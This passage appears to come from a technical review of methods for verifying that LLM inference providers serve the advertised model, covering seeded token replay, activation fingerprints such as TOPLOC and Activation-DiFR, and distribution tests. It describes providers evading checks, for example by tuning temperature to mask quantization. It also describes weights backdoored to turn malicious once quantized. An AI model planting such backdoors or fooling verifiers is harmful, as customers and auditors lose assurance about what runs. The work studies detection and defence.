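| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Even the wrong seed leaves most tokens unchanged, because at most positions one token is so probable that almost any seed would produce it. A match rate of 85% can therefore occur even when the provider ignored the seed.

For the two smaller models, every honest run matches more often than every faulty one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two groups overlap. The faulty run at temperature 1.1 used the same type of GPU and software as the verifier, so the temperature was the only source of disagreement, and it changed about 1% of tokens. Moving an honest run to an A100 changed about 3%. If a verifier accepts A100s as honest, the faulty run will therefore match more often than some honest ones.

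Karvonen and colleagues repeated the analysis with three definitions of an honest run. When provider and verifier both used an H200 with the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. When the honest runs included all the vLLM set-ups, the test could no longer distinguish the temperature change from noise. Adding the Hugging Face run made the FP8 KV cache difficult to detect too. The test still detected 4-bit weights and wrong seeds under all three definitions.

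Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face run from their main results because it deviated about as much as the FP8 KV cache. It seems to have been even further from the reference. Before capping, its average margin was 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the FP8 KV cache and 0.05 for 4-bit weights. A few very large margins account for much of the Hugging Face average, which is probably why the test could still recognise 4-bit weights after capping. Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether the mixture-of-experts design or the details of the two software libraries caused the difference.

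The exclusion is defensible, since a customer may well care about a change of that size whatever its cause. But the published FP8 KV cache result therefore holds for a verifier who would reject a provider for using a standard library. A verifier who wants to accept that library would have to give up detecting the quantized cache, use a separate reference for each library, or rely on more detailed evidence.

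Running every acceptable combination of GPU and software takes a lot of work, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest a shortcut. The verifier makes a small deliberate change to a single reference, such as an FP8 KV cache or a temperature of 1.1, and accepts any provider that deviates from the original reference no more than the changed version does. This gives the verifier a clear limit without guessing which machines the provider owns, but it can't catch that change or anything milder.

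### Matching the reference to the advertised precision

Even when a provider openly sells a 4-bit model, a customer may want to check that it is the right one. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can prepare weights that behave like a clean model at full precision but act maliciously once quantized. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, presented at ICML 2026, tested whether Token-DiFR can detect such weights.

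With a full-precision reference, the method flagged honest 4-bit services as adversarial too, so it couldn't separate the two cases. This happened across three small models, two 4-bit formats and three attacks, which made the models refuse harmless requests, insert particular content or write insecure code. The method worked as designed, because the 4-bit service did differ from a full-precision model, but the size of that difference didn't indicate whether anyone had tampered with the weights.

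The paper's remedy is precision-matched calibration, in which the verifier compares a 4-bit service with its own 4-bit quantization of a clean model. With this calibration, the test flagged every malicious model and none of the clean ones. An early version of Karvonen's software package, *token-difr*, lets the verifier make similar comparisons for 8-bit services by running the reference with FP8 weights or an FP8 KV cache.

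These results cover models with at most a few billion parameters and one family of attacks, so they don't establish an error rate for large commercial services. The verifier must also know which 4-bit format the provider uses, and the label may not specify it.

### Rare sampler bugs and the choice of average

Quantization slightly disturbs every token, whereas a bug may affect only a few. Karvonen and colleagues simulated two versions of their sampler bug, each affecting 1% of tokens. The version described earlier chose at random between the top two tokens (k = 2), and the other chose among the top 32 (k = 32).

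On Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary average of capped margins detected both bugs with modest batches. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed the k = 2 bug and did worse on the k = 32 bug than cross-entropy, a simpler baseline. Before capping, the average margin was 0.02 for honest runs on an A100 and rounded to 0.00 for the run with the k = 2 bug, so the bug's few bad tokens changed the average less than an ordinary change of GPU did.

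Those bad tokens are easy to spot individually. When the sampler picks the second-ranked token where the first has a probability above 95%, it returns a token that the top-p filter should have removed. The reference would have ruled out 0.31% of the tokens in the k = 2 run, compared with 0.01% to 0.12% in the honest vLLM runs. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, that is about 31 such tokens for the k = 2 run and at most 12 for an honest run.

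Karvonen and colleagues detected the k = 2 bug with the average of extreme scores mentioned earlier. They set every margin below the 99.99th percentile of the honest runs to zero and capped the rest. The paper gives the cap as the 99.99th percentile in one place and the 99.999th in another. With the lower cap, the statistic effectively counts the extreme tokens in the batch.

The best cap depends on what the verifier is trying to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cap at the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for detecting quantization, because it suppresses the rare large margins that honest runs also produce. A cap at the 99.999th percentile worked better for rare bugs, because those large margins are the evidence of a bug. They recommend running several versions in parallel, which takes almost no extra computation once the verifier has the logits. But each additional version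 adds another chance of a false alarm, so the verifier has to set their thresholds jointly.

### What the verifier can do without the seed

If the provider doesn't support seeds, the verifier can still calculate the probability p that the reference model assigns to each returned token. The token's cross-entropy is −ln p, so unlikely tokens score high. The average over many tokens should rise if the provider runs a model that differs from the reference.

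In the three-token example, the reference gives token 1 a probability of 47% and token 2 a probability of 43%, with cross-entropies of 0.76 and 0.86. The provider returned token 1, but sampling with the seed should have produced token 2. The wrong token therefore has a slightly better cross-entropy than the right one, and a verifier without the seed cannot tell that token 2 was correct.

Ordinary sampling randomness also hides small faults. On Llama 3.1 8B, honest tokens had an average cross-entropy of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.92, and 4-bit weights raised the average to 0.56. They raised the average margin by less, 0.04, but honest margins had a standard deviation of only 0.04. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that cross-entropy needs 5 to 10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization. The sample-size formula suggests an even larger gap for this model,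 about 4,800 tokens for cross-entropy and 270 for Token-DiFR, although it uses rounded averages and leaves out the tokens that the filters removed.

The average also depends on what the model is writing. A list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a list of random ones, even if the provider generated both correctly. The verifier therefore has to compare answers to the same prompts, or at least the same mix of prompts.

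Cross-entropy detection uses only the average, so a dishonest provider can hide quantization by lowering the temperature. Quantization makes the returned tokens slightly less probable under the reference model, and a lower temperature makes them more probable again. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.89 for a 4-bit model and to 0.96 for a model with an FP8 KV cache, which reduced cross-entropy detection to nearly chance. Token-DiFR still detected both. For the 4-bit Llama, the average margin rose from 0.04 to 0.05 because the lower temperature also departed from the specification.

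That attack was not perfectly tuned, since the adjusted 4-bit Llama had an average cross-entropy of 0.46, below the honest 0.50. The test flagged only scores that were too high, and a two-sided test might have caught it. But for Qwen3-8B the adjusted average was 0.37 against an honest 0.38, and a careful provider could presumably get as close with Llama by choosing a temperature between 0.89 and 1.0.

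*API-TAIL* (2026), a method for detecting providers that substitute a different model, makes this trick less useful. It estimates the temperature that best fits the whole batch, corrects for it, and then counts the responses that are still unusual for the claimed model. On 26 honest endpoints, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of the responses came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Substituting a model is usually a much larger change than quantization, so these figures don't show that the method would catch an FP8 KV cache.

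Cross-entropy has one advantage over the plain average of margins. Raising the temperature makes the sampler choose less probable tokens throughout the text, and cross-entropy measures this directly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected the temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 that Token-DiFR missed with the mixed honest runs. A verifier with the seed can calculate both scores from the same replay.

### What the provider has to share

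To check ordinary traffic at nonzero temperatures, a verifier needs the model's weights, the seed, the sampler settings and an exact description of how the provider's software turns a seed into random numbers. This is straightforward for vLLM, because its code is public and accepts a seed with each request. A provider with its own sampler would have to publish it or offer a standard mode for verification. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this burden is small because the core of a sampler is typically a few dozen lines of code and rarely limits a server's speed.

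The margin formula applies only to Gumbel-Max, but replay with a shared seed can work with other samplers. Some samplers divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments sized by each token's probability, then choose the token whose segment contains a random number. The verifier can check how far that number falls from the claimed token's segment. For more complicated samplers, Karvonen and colleagues propose a simulation in which the verifier adds small random errors to its own logits, runs the provider's sampling procedure about a thousand times with the known seed, and counts how often the claimed token comes out. If the token almost never comes out, it is hard to explain as the result of numerical noise.

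If a provider stores the seed with each request, the verifier can also check old traffic. The ICML version of the paper presents this as a new capability, because an auditor could choose logged requests after the provider had answered them. A provider that didn't know which requests would be audited could not use the correct model only for those. By pooling 5,000 to 10,000 tokens from many answers, the verifier can tell whether the service was running correctly, but it usually can't tell whether one particular short answer came from the right model.

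### Speculative decoding

Many providers speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The server accepts a proposed token if the large model assigns it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the draft model's. After a rejection, the server draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution. If it accepts every proposal, it draws one extra token from the large model. Karvonen and colleagues put the typical speedup at two to three times.

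This procedure doesn't change the output probabilities. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared about 9,200 tokens generated each way and found no detectable difference in token frequencies. But the same seed can lead to a different token, because the server uses its random numbers for different decisions. A verifier that assumed ordinary Gumbel-Max sampling would find many mismatches even if the provider was honest. Checking several tokens together also changes the arithmetic. With a quantized model on an Apple GPU, processing the last five tokens as a group instead of one by one shifted logits by up to about 0.1, enough to change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

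Karvonen and colleagues did not test Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, because the version of vLLM they used didn't support it. They outline a method in which the server records whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement or an extra token. The verifier would then replay the text through both the draft model and the large one, and calculate how likely each recorded outcome was given the seed. The provider would have to share its draft model.

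The gap matters more now that vLLM supports the technique. vLLM (2026) describes a feature that adjusts how many proposed tokens are checked at each step, since checking too many slows down a busy server. The sequence of random decisions can therefore depend on traffic, which a verifier cannot infer from the text alone.

Tying random numbers to token positions could solve part of the problem. The system in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) generates each random number from the request's seed and the token's position in the text, with separate streams for proposals, acceptance decisions and sampling from the large model. A position then gets the same random numbers however the server schedules its work. *On the SPOT* (2026) goes further for diffusion language models, which fill in blocks of text instead of writing from left to right. Its method gives the draft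 and main models the same Gumbel noise at each position and accepts a proposal only if both produce the same token. This provably yields the same text as ordinary generation with that noise, at least when the arithmetic is exact. If providers adopted a similar rule for standard language models, a verifier could in principle ignore the draft model and use the ordinary margin. Nobody has measured how well Token-DiFR would detect quantization under either scheme.

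### Greedy spot checks

Customers who cannot get a provider's seeds can still check answers at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), which requires only the weights and the prompt format. Karvonen and colleagues used this approach to audit five public Llama services. The later version of their package, *token-difr*, supports only greedy decoding for checks of outside providers, on the grounds that providers don't handle seeds in a standard way.

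Customers don't need their own GPU to use the package. It collects answers through OpenRouter and sends them to a second company, Fireworks, which returns the probability its copy of the model gave each token. According to the package's documentation, a check with 100 prompts and 200 tokens per answer costs less than two cents. The result is only as trustworthy as Fireworks' copy, so the documentation recommends comparing it with the developer's own service or with a model run locally.

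A low match rate can have harmless causes, some of which lower it more than quantization does. According to the documentation, FP8 weights lower the match rate by an estimated 1 to 3 percentage points. A different system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation, can lower it by 5 to 20. Most providers return text instead of token numbers, so the verifier has to split the text back into tokens. The same text can sometimes be split in more than one way, which lowers the match rate by another 1 to 3 points. A service that runs the model in BF16 as advertised but returns only text can therefore look much like an FP8 service that returns its tokens directly.

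The documentation also treats the 20,000 tokens as independent and claims that match rates vary by only about 0.1 percentage points between runs. That is the standard error for independent tokens with a 98% match rate, but tokens from the same answer are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger when the verifier switches to new prompts. The package has no universal pass mark. Its documentation recommends comparing several providers of the same model and investigating one that scores 94% when the others score 98%.

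Greedy checks work well for finding accidental faults that affect all traffic, such as a wrong chat template or a damaged copy of the weights. They don't test the random part of the sampler, because greedy requests don't use it. They are also easy for a dishonest provider to recognise, because the temperature is part of the request. A provider that ran the correct model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for everything else would pass every greedy check.

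## Controlled experiments: activation fingerprints and what they cost to send

Activation fingerprints can reveal quantization from a handful of tokens, while the token test needs hundreds or thousands. The difficulty is making them small enough to send. For each token, the final layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama produces 4,096 numbers, which take up 8,192 bytes in BF16. The text of a typical token takes up about four bytes.

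A useful fingerprint has to be short and change only slightly when the activations change slightly. A cryptographic hash would reduce the vector to 32 bytes, but changing a single bit of the input produces an unrelated hash. Numerical noise would therefore make almost every comparison fail even when the provider is honest, unless the verifier reproduced the provider's GPU rounding exactly, as Cankaya proposes. TOPLOC meets both requirements by sending the largest activations, LOGIC by sending the log-probabilities that the model derives from the activations, and Activation-DiFR by sending random combinations of the activations. The verifier compares what it receives with values from its own copy of the model and doesn't need the sampling seed.

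### TOPLOC: the largest activations

Prime Intellect trains models on other people's computers, and it developed TOPLOC to check the work done on them. The provider collects the final-layer activations for 32 tokens, which is 131,072 numbers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It then records the positions and values of the 128 largest.

Listing these activations directly would take 528 bytes, since each position needs 17 bits and each value 16. TOPLOC roughly halves this by encoding the list as a polynomial. Suppose the provider kept only two activations, a 5 at position 3 and a 13 at position 7. The line y = 2x − 1 passes through both points, so the provider can send the two coefficients, 2 and −1, instead of four numbers. The verifier recovers the 13 by setting x to 7. Setting x to 4 gives 7, but this doesn't correspond to any activation the provider kept.

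A polynomial with 128 coefficients can pass through 128 points in the same way. TOPLOC uses whole-number arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so each coefficient fits in two bytes. The coefficients take 256 bytes, and two more bytes store what the verifier needs to convert the positions. This makes 258 bytes for 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the 262,144 bytes the raw activations would take.

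The verifier runs the finished text through the model, finds its own 128 largest activations and looks up their positions in the provider's polynomial. If the provider ran the correct model, most positions appear on both lists and the values nearly agree. If it ran a very different model, many of the verifier's positions are missing from the provider's list, and the polynomial returns meaningless values for them. The verifier rejects the batch when the disagreement exceeds a fixed limit.

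### LOGIC: the most likely tokens

TOPLOC usually requires a provider to modify its serving software. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) avoids this by using log-probabilities, which most serving engines can already return. The paper describes the method for Inference.net, a company whose network lets any GPU owner sign up and answer customers' requests.

For each token it generates, the provider records the 20 most likely candidates and their log-probabilities. It rounds the log-probabilities to the nearest 0.001, sorts them and stores the gaps between neighbours, which are smaller than the values. After ordinary file compression, the record takes 25 to 31 bytes per token. The provider has to send this record for every token because it doesn't know which tokens the verifier will check.

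The verifier chooses 10 positions at random from the answer and recomputes the log-probabilities there. It keeps the candidates that appear on both its own list and the provider's, usually 10 to 20 per position, and pools the values from each party into a set. It then compares the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which calculates the share of each set that falls below every cut-off and takes the largest difference between the two shares. The test converts that difference into a p-value, and Inference.net accepts the provider if the p-value is at least 0.95.

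This is an unusual use of a p-value because the two sets of values are not independent. Both parties calculate log-probabilities for the same tokens in the same contexts, so an honest provider's values are nearly identical to the verifier's and the p-value is close to 1. If the sets were independent samples from the same distribution, p-values would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, and only about 5% of honest providers would pass. The 0.95 is therefore a cut-off on a similarity score, and the false-alarm rate can't be inferred from it. With 200 values from each party, it allows a difference of about 5 percentage points between the shares.

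Singh tested the method with 10,000 prompts on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Honest machines scored above 0.999 on both an H100 and an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Machines running an FP8 version scored about 0.15, and those running the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored about 0.006. Singh reports that the scores perfectly separated honest from dishonest machines. These are the company's own results for one small model. The overhead figures and detection scores also come from different settings. The record of 25 to 31 bytes holds 20 candidates per token, whereas the detection tests used 10 candidates and 40 sampled positions.

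Singh also argues that log-probabilities are less sensitive to hardware than activations are. But Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, a report on training a model across volunteers' machines, found vLLM's log-probabilities too numerically unstable to use in training and recomputed them on their own cluster. Training may need more exact values than LOGIC does, because LOGIC compares the overall distribution of log-probabilities. However, this comparison can miss an error that raises some log-probabilities and lowers others, since the two distributions can still look much the same. Singh partly addresses this by also tracking the correlation between matching pairs.

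### Activation-DiFR: random combinations

Karvonen and colleagues designed Activation-DiFR as a companion to their token test. The provider and verifier first agree on a seed, separate from the sampling seed, and use it to generate the same random matrix P. The matrix has k rows and D columns, where D is the length of the activation vector and k is much smaller. The rows are unit vectors at right angles to one another, so no two measure the same thing.

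The provider multiplies its activation vector a by the matrix and sends the result, f = Pa, which contains only k numbers. The verifier replays the text, obtains its own vector â and calculates f̂ = Pâ. The score is the Euclidean distance between the fingerprints:

d = √( (f₁ − f̂₁)² + … + (fₖ − f̂ₖ)² ).

With k = 2, for example, fingerprints of (1.2, −0.7) and (0.9, −0.3) are √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 apart.

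Matrix multiplication is linear, so f − f̂ equals P(a − â). The score therefore depends only on the difference between the two activation vectors. Let r be the length of that difference. Measured along a full set of D perpendicular directions, its squared components would add up to r². Since the directions are random, none is favoured, and each squared component averages r²/D. Keeping k of them gives

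average of d² = (k/D) × r².

For D = 4,096 and k = 8, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 512 on average and the distance itself by a factor of about 23. The distances caused by honest noise and by real faults shrink by the same factor, so the verifier can still tell which is larger.

One random draw can capture more or less than the average share. The relative standard deviation of the squared distance is

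√( 2(D − k) / (k(D + 2)) ) ≈ √(2/k),

where the approximation holds when k is much smaller than D. That is 100% for k = 2, 50% for k = 8 and 25% for k = 32. D barely affects the result, so eight numbers measure the difference between two vectors of 100,000 activations about as precisely as between two of 4,096.

### Why eight numbers can be enough

Karvonen and colleagues justify the compression with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma guarantees that, for any m vectors and any tolerance ε, some projection onto few enough dimensions preserves the distance between every pair to within that tolerance, after rescaling. The number of dimensions grows with the logarithm of m and doesn't depend on the vectors' original length. A standard version, stated for squared distances, requires

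k ≥ 4 ln m / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

For 1,000 vectors and a tolerance of 50%, that comes to 332 dimensions. A fingerprint of eight numbers is far too short for the guarantee to apply.

The guarantee is stronger than a verifier needs. It covers all roughly 500,000 pairs among 1,000 vectors, but the verifier compares only one pair at each token position. The verifier also doesn't need an accurate value for each distance, because it averages over several tokens and checks whether the distances are larger than the noise in honest serving would produce.

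Suppose every faulty difference is twice as long as every honest one, so its squared length is four times as large. With k = 8, the faulty fingerprint would score worse than the honest one about 97% of the time on a single token. With four tokens, this would rise to 99.99%, provided the projection's random error is independent from token to token. The projection therefore makes a fault only slightly harder to detect when the fault is clearly larger than the noise.

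The differences across real tokens are less uniform than this. Their size varies, and a fault may push the activations in a similar direction each time. If the parties also use the same matrix for every token, it could understate every difference in the batch, and averaging wouldn't correct the error. Experiments are needed to show how well short fingerprints work in practice.

### Results on the hardest model

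Karvonen and colleagues scored Activation-DiFR on the same runs as their token test. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, again the hardest of the three models. Each cell lists the AUC, then the AUC at 1% false positives.

| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 / 0.666 | 0.921 / 0.512 | 0.848 / 0.508 | 0.852 / 0.508 |
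| 2 | 0.9997 / 0.985 | 0.951 / 0.571 | 0.858 / 0.507 | 0.862 / 0.508 |
| 4 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.984 / 0.700 | 0.866 / 0.507 | 0.871 / 0.508 |
| 8 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.929 | 0.869 / 0.507 | 0.875 / 0.508 |
| 16 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.867 / 0.506 | 0.876 / 0.507 |

The abstract's claim that two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization is based on the ordinary AUC of 0.9997. The stricter score of 0.985 corresponds to an average catch rate of about 97%, which rises to 100% with four tokens. The FP8 KV cache takes more tokens to detect, with a catch rate of about 40% at four tokens, 86% at eight and over 99% at sixteen. The token test needed 1,000 tokens to detect 4-bit quantization and 10,000 to detect the FP8 KV cache.

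Changes to the two 8-billion-parameter models were even easier to detect. A verifier needed one to four tokens to detect 4-bit weights if the fingerprint was long enough, and about four tokens with k = 8 to detect the FP8 KV cache on Llama. A single short answer therefore has enough tokens to test.

The seed and temperature used to sample a text don't change how the model processes the finished text, so the verifier obtains the same activations even if the provider used the wrong settings. The AUC of about 0.86 for these two faults is therefore misleading. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their classifiers can detect differences between GPUs rather than settings. The wrong-seed run exactly matched the verifier's hardware, but only one of the four set-ups that produced the honest batches did.

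A calculation supports this explanation. If the classifier could perfectly distinguish the wrong-seed run from the three mismatched honest set-ups by their hardware noise, but could only guess when comparing it with the matching one, the AUC would be ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875. The AUC at 1% false positives would be 0.5075. At one token, the measured values of this second score were 0.5075 for the wrong seed and 0.5076 for the temperature change. Such a classifier would flag providers for having the same GPU as the verifier. The AUC at 1% false positives largely removes this artefact, which is another reason to prefer it here.

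### What the fingerprints cost

Sending fewer numbers per token, or sending them for only some tokens, makes fingerprints smaller. Karvonen and colleagues tried many combinations on groups of 32 tokens, always with the FP8 KV cache as the fault. The table shows the fewest bytes per token, averaged over the group, that each method needed to reach a given AUC at 1% false positives.

| Target AUC | Llama 3.1 8B, both on H200: Activation-DiFR / TOPLOC | Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200: Activation-DiFR / TOPLOC | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200: Activation-DiFR / TOPLOC |
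|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 / 0.219 | 0.156 / 0.312 | 1.438 / 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 / 0.406 | 0.219 / 0.438 | 2 / 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 / 0.625 | 0.281 / 0.562 | 7.25 / 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 30 / 54 |

On Llama, Activation-DiFR reached the highest target at 0.375 bytes per token, or 12 bytes for the whole group of 32 tokens. A provider could use those 12 bytes to send four numbers from each of three tokens, for example. A cut-down version of TOPLOC reached the same target with 24 bytes, which is a fairer comparison than TOPLOC's standard proof, which takes 258 bytes for the same 32 tokens.

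These sizes assume that each number takes one byte. Sending the numbers in BF16 would take two bytes each, doubling the 12 bytes to 24. The assumption applies equally to both methods, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but a provider that wants the smaller size would have to round its fingerprints to 8 bits and check that the rounding doesn't hide the fault.

Mismatched hardware has a much larger effect. For a target of 0.999 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.281 bytes per token when both parties used an H200 and 7.25 when the provider used an A100, about 26 times as much. For TOPLOC, the requirement rose from 0.562 to 32 bytes per token. A verifier that keeps a reference machine for each common GPU type could avoid most of this increase. Even at 7.25 bytes per token, the fingerprints for a 1,000-token answer total only about 7 kilobytes, so a provider is more likely to object to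 changing its software than to sending the data.

Activation-DiFR reduces communication by 25–75%, according to both the abstract and the ICML version by Karvonen and colleagues, but the savings in the table run from 43% to 86%. They are 43–50% on matched hardware and, as the target rises, 80%, 86%, 77% and 44% on mismatched hardware. The low end of the published range may come from Qwen3-8B, which the table leaves out. The high end understates the best results. On mismatched hardware, the saving is smallest at the strictest target, where a cautious verifier would most want it.

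Karvonen and colleagues don't explain why random combinations of activations work better than the largest activations. A plausible reason is that every number in an Activation-DiFR fingerprint depends on all the activations in a vector, including the many small ones that TOPLOC discards and that quantization also disturbs.

### Whether TOPLOC detects quantization

Prime Intellect's developers reported that TOPLOC detected changes to the model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy in their tests. Jaghouar and colleagues also say it reliably detects quantized models. But Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's approach fails on minor deviations such as quantization.

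The disagreement is mostly about the threshold. TOPLOC originally used one fixed threshold for all models. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold can't detect small changes, and in their own experiments they instead fitted a classifier to each combination of model and fault. TOPLOC's fingerprints then detected both 4-bit weights and the FP8 KV cache, so the largest activations do contain evidence of quantization. On matched hardware, detecting the FP8 KV cache took less than a byte per token, as the cost table shows.

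A single limit has to be loose enough to accept the noisiest honest set-up on any model, so small faults on a quieter model can pass. Reducing the weights to 4 bits also disturbs the activations much more than storing the KV cache in FP8, so perfect detection of one format doesn't guarantee detection of another. A verifier using TOPLOC to detect quantization should set limits separately for each model and test them on the specific format it wants to detect.

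### A matching fingerprint doesn't show who wrote the text

All three schemes show that the text is consistent with the model, but not that the model wrote it, because a provider can run any text through the correct model and send the resulting fingerprints.

Karvonen and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that cheating this way saves neither computation nor memory, because the provider still has to run the correct model. But by their own figures, reading a finished text is three to five times as fast as generating it, so the extra pass costs only a fifth to a third as much as honest generation. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run as the large one, the provider could cheat for about 30 to 43% of the honest cost. It would need enough memory for both models, but it would still save money on long answers.

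Singh presents LOGIC as resistant to a related trick, in which the provider processes the prompt with the correct model and then writes the answer with a cheaper one. LOGIC detects this if the provider sends the cheaper model's log-probabilities, but not if the provider runs the finished answer through the correct model and sends the correct model's log-probabilities instead.

Singh also claims that TOPLOC checks only the prompt and would miss such a switch entirely, but this seems to be a misunderstanding. The verifier uses prefill to recompute the activations for the whole text, including the answer. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, the proofs cover the activations the provider produced while generating. The example code for Prime Intellect's TOPLOC package also builds proofs from both the prompt and the generated tokens.

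The better defense is to check the tokens as well, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR. Accidental faults and careless cheating then show up in the fingerprints within a few tokens. A provider that generates text with a 4-bit model and replays the text in BF16 passes the fingerprint test, but Token-DiFR still detects the substitution. In that case all the evidence comes from the tokens, so the verifier again needs a shared sampling seed and a large batch.

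### Fingerprints in a training run: INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in 2025 while training INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The company improved an existing model through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Volunteers' machines generated the attempts, and a trusted cluster used them to update the weights. Generating the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the weights, so a dishonest volunteer could have saved a lot by running a smaller or quantized model. That model's text would then have gone into the training data.

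Each volunteer's machine captured the final-layer activations as it generated text and turned them into a TOPLOC proof every 32 tokens. The CPU did this while the GPU generated the next tokens, and Jaghouar and colleagues report a slowdown of about 1%. Trusted validators replayed a random selection of the submissions, usually within a minute, and volunteers couldn't tell which ones would be chosen. If a submission failed, the network discarded it, fined the volunteer and removed the machine from the pool.

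The validators also ran checks aimed at cheating that fingerprints can't detect:

- They required each answer either to reach the maximum length or to end with a stop token that the model had given a probability above 0.1. This prevented volunteers from cutting answers short to save computation.
- They recalculated which problems each machine should have received, using a seed based on the machine's address and the training step, so volunteers couldn't pick easy ones.
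- They looked at the probabilities that the correct model gave to the chosen tokens. In honest text most of these are close to 1. If a smaller model wrote the text and the correct model only read it, a second cluster appears near 0, made up of tokens that the correct model would almost never have chosen.

The last check directly addresses the objection about who wrote the text, but it is better at detecting large substitutions than quantization. A 4-bit version of a model mostly makes the same choices as the original, so it would add few tokens near 0. A volunteer who generated text with a 4-bit copy and replayed it at full precision might well have passed every check. The training run can't show how often this happened, because the operators had no independent record of which volunteers were honest.

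Prime Intellect later strengthened the sampling check in TOPLOC v2 by making the sampler's Gumbel noise reproducible. This lets the validator test individual token choices, much as Token-DiFR does. The company used TOPLOC v2 for SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate training data, and says more than 1,250 GPUs joined within three days.

Some of the models in SYNTHETIC-2 were too large for one machine, so the network split each model's layers among several volunteers, who passed activations from one to the next. If the final output passes verification, the network treats everyone in the group as honest and rewards them all. If it fails, the validator replays the proofs stage by stage until it finds the first machine whose activations are wrong, and withholds that volunteer's reward. A token check could show that something in the group had gone wrong, but not which machine was responsible.

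## Controlled experiments: comparing a service's text with a trusted copy of the model

Activation fingerprints and seeded replay both need the provider's help. A customer who receives only text and doesn't know the seed can still check whether the service's answers come from the same probability distribution as the reference implementation's.

Sampling randomness then hides small faults, as it does with average cross-entropy. Researchers have tried to make up for the lost sensitivity by using more of each answer or choosing better prompts.

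### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats an audit as a two-sample test. The verifier sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and the reference copy, then tests whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Their preferred choice was the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If P is the reference's distribution and Q the service's, then

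MMD = (average similarity of two answers from P) + (average similarity of two answers from Q) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each).

When P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Suppose a prompt has a one-word answer. The reference returns "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, while the service returns "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, two from the service with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.50 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. Adding the squared changes in each word's probability gives the same number, 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. For longer answers, the Hamming version adds up these squared changes over every position.

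The MMD with a Hamming kernel compares only how common each word is at each position, so it misses changes in how words combine. If the reference is equally likely to answer "New York" or "Los Angeles", and a broken service is equally likely to answer "New Angeles" or "Los York", the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because the Hamming kernel works with few samples. Some other kernels can in principle detect any difference. One counts only identical answers, but two long answers are rarely identical, so a small sample gives the verifier almost no information.

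The measured MMD differs from zero by chance even when the service runs the same model as the reference. To set a threshold, the verifier draws two samples from the reference, calculates the MMD between them, and repeats this many times. The service fails if its MMD is larger than about 95% of these values.

In the main experiment, the models continued 25 short Wikipedia excerpts in five languages. Gao and colleagues collected 250 continuations at temperature 1, an average of ten per excerpt. Each was up to 50 tokens long, for a total of at most 12,500 tokens. The table shows the test's power, meaning the share of altered services it flags, when the reference runs at 32 bits.

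| Model | Power against 4-bit weights | Power against 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% |

The test wrongly flagged 4 to 7% of honest samples, close to the intended 5%. It flagged 8-bit weights in Gemma 2 about as often as honest samples, which is no better than guessing. The paper's abstract gives a median power of 77.4%, but that figure covers several kinds of alteration, including watermarking. In the table, the median is 96% for 4-bit weights and 33% for 8-bit weights. The test usually detected 8-bit weights in Llama 3 8B but almost never in Llama 3.1 8B, so a verifier has to measure the power for each model separately.

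The test also struggled to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights. This is convenient for auditing, since few customers would object to a 16-bit service.

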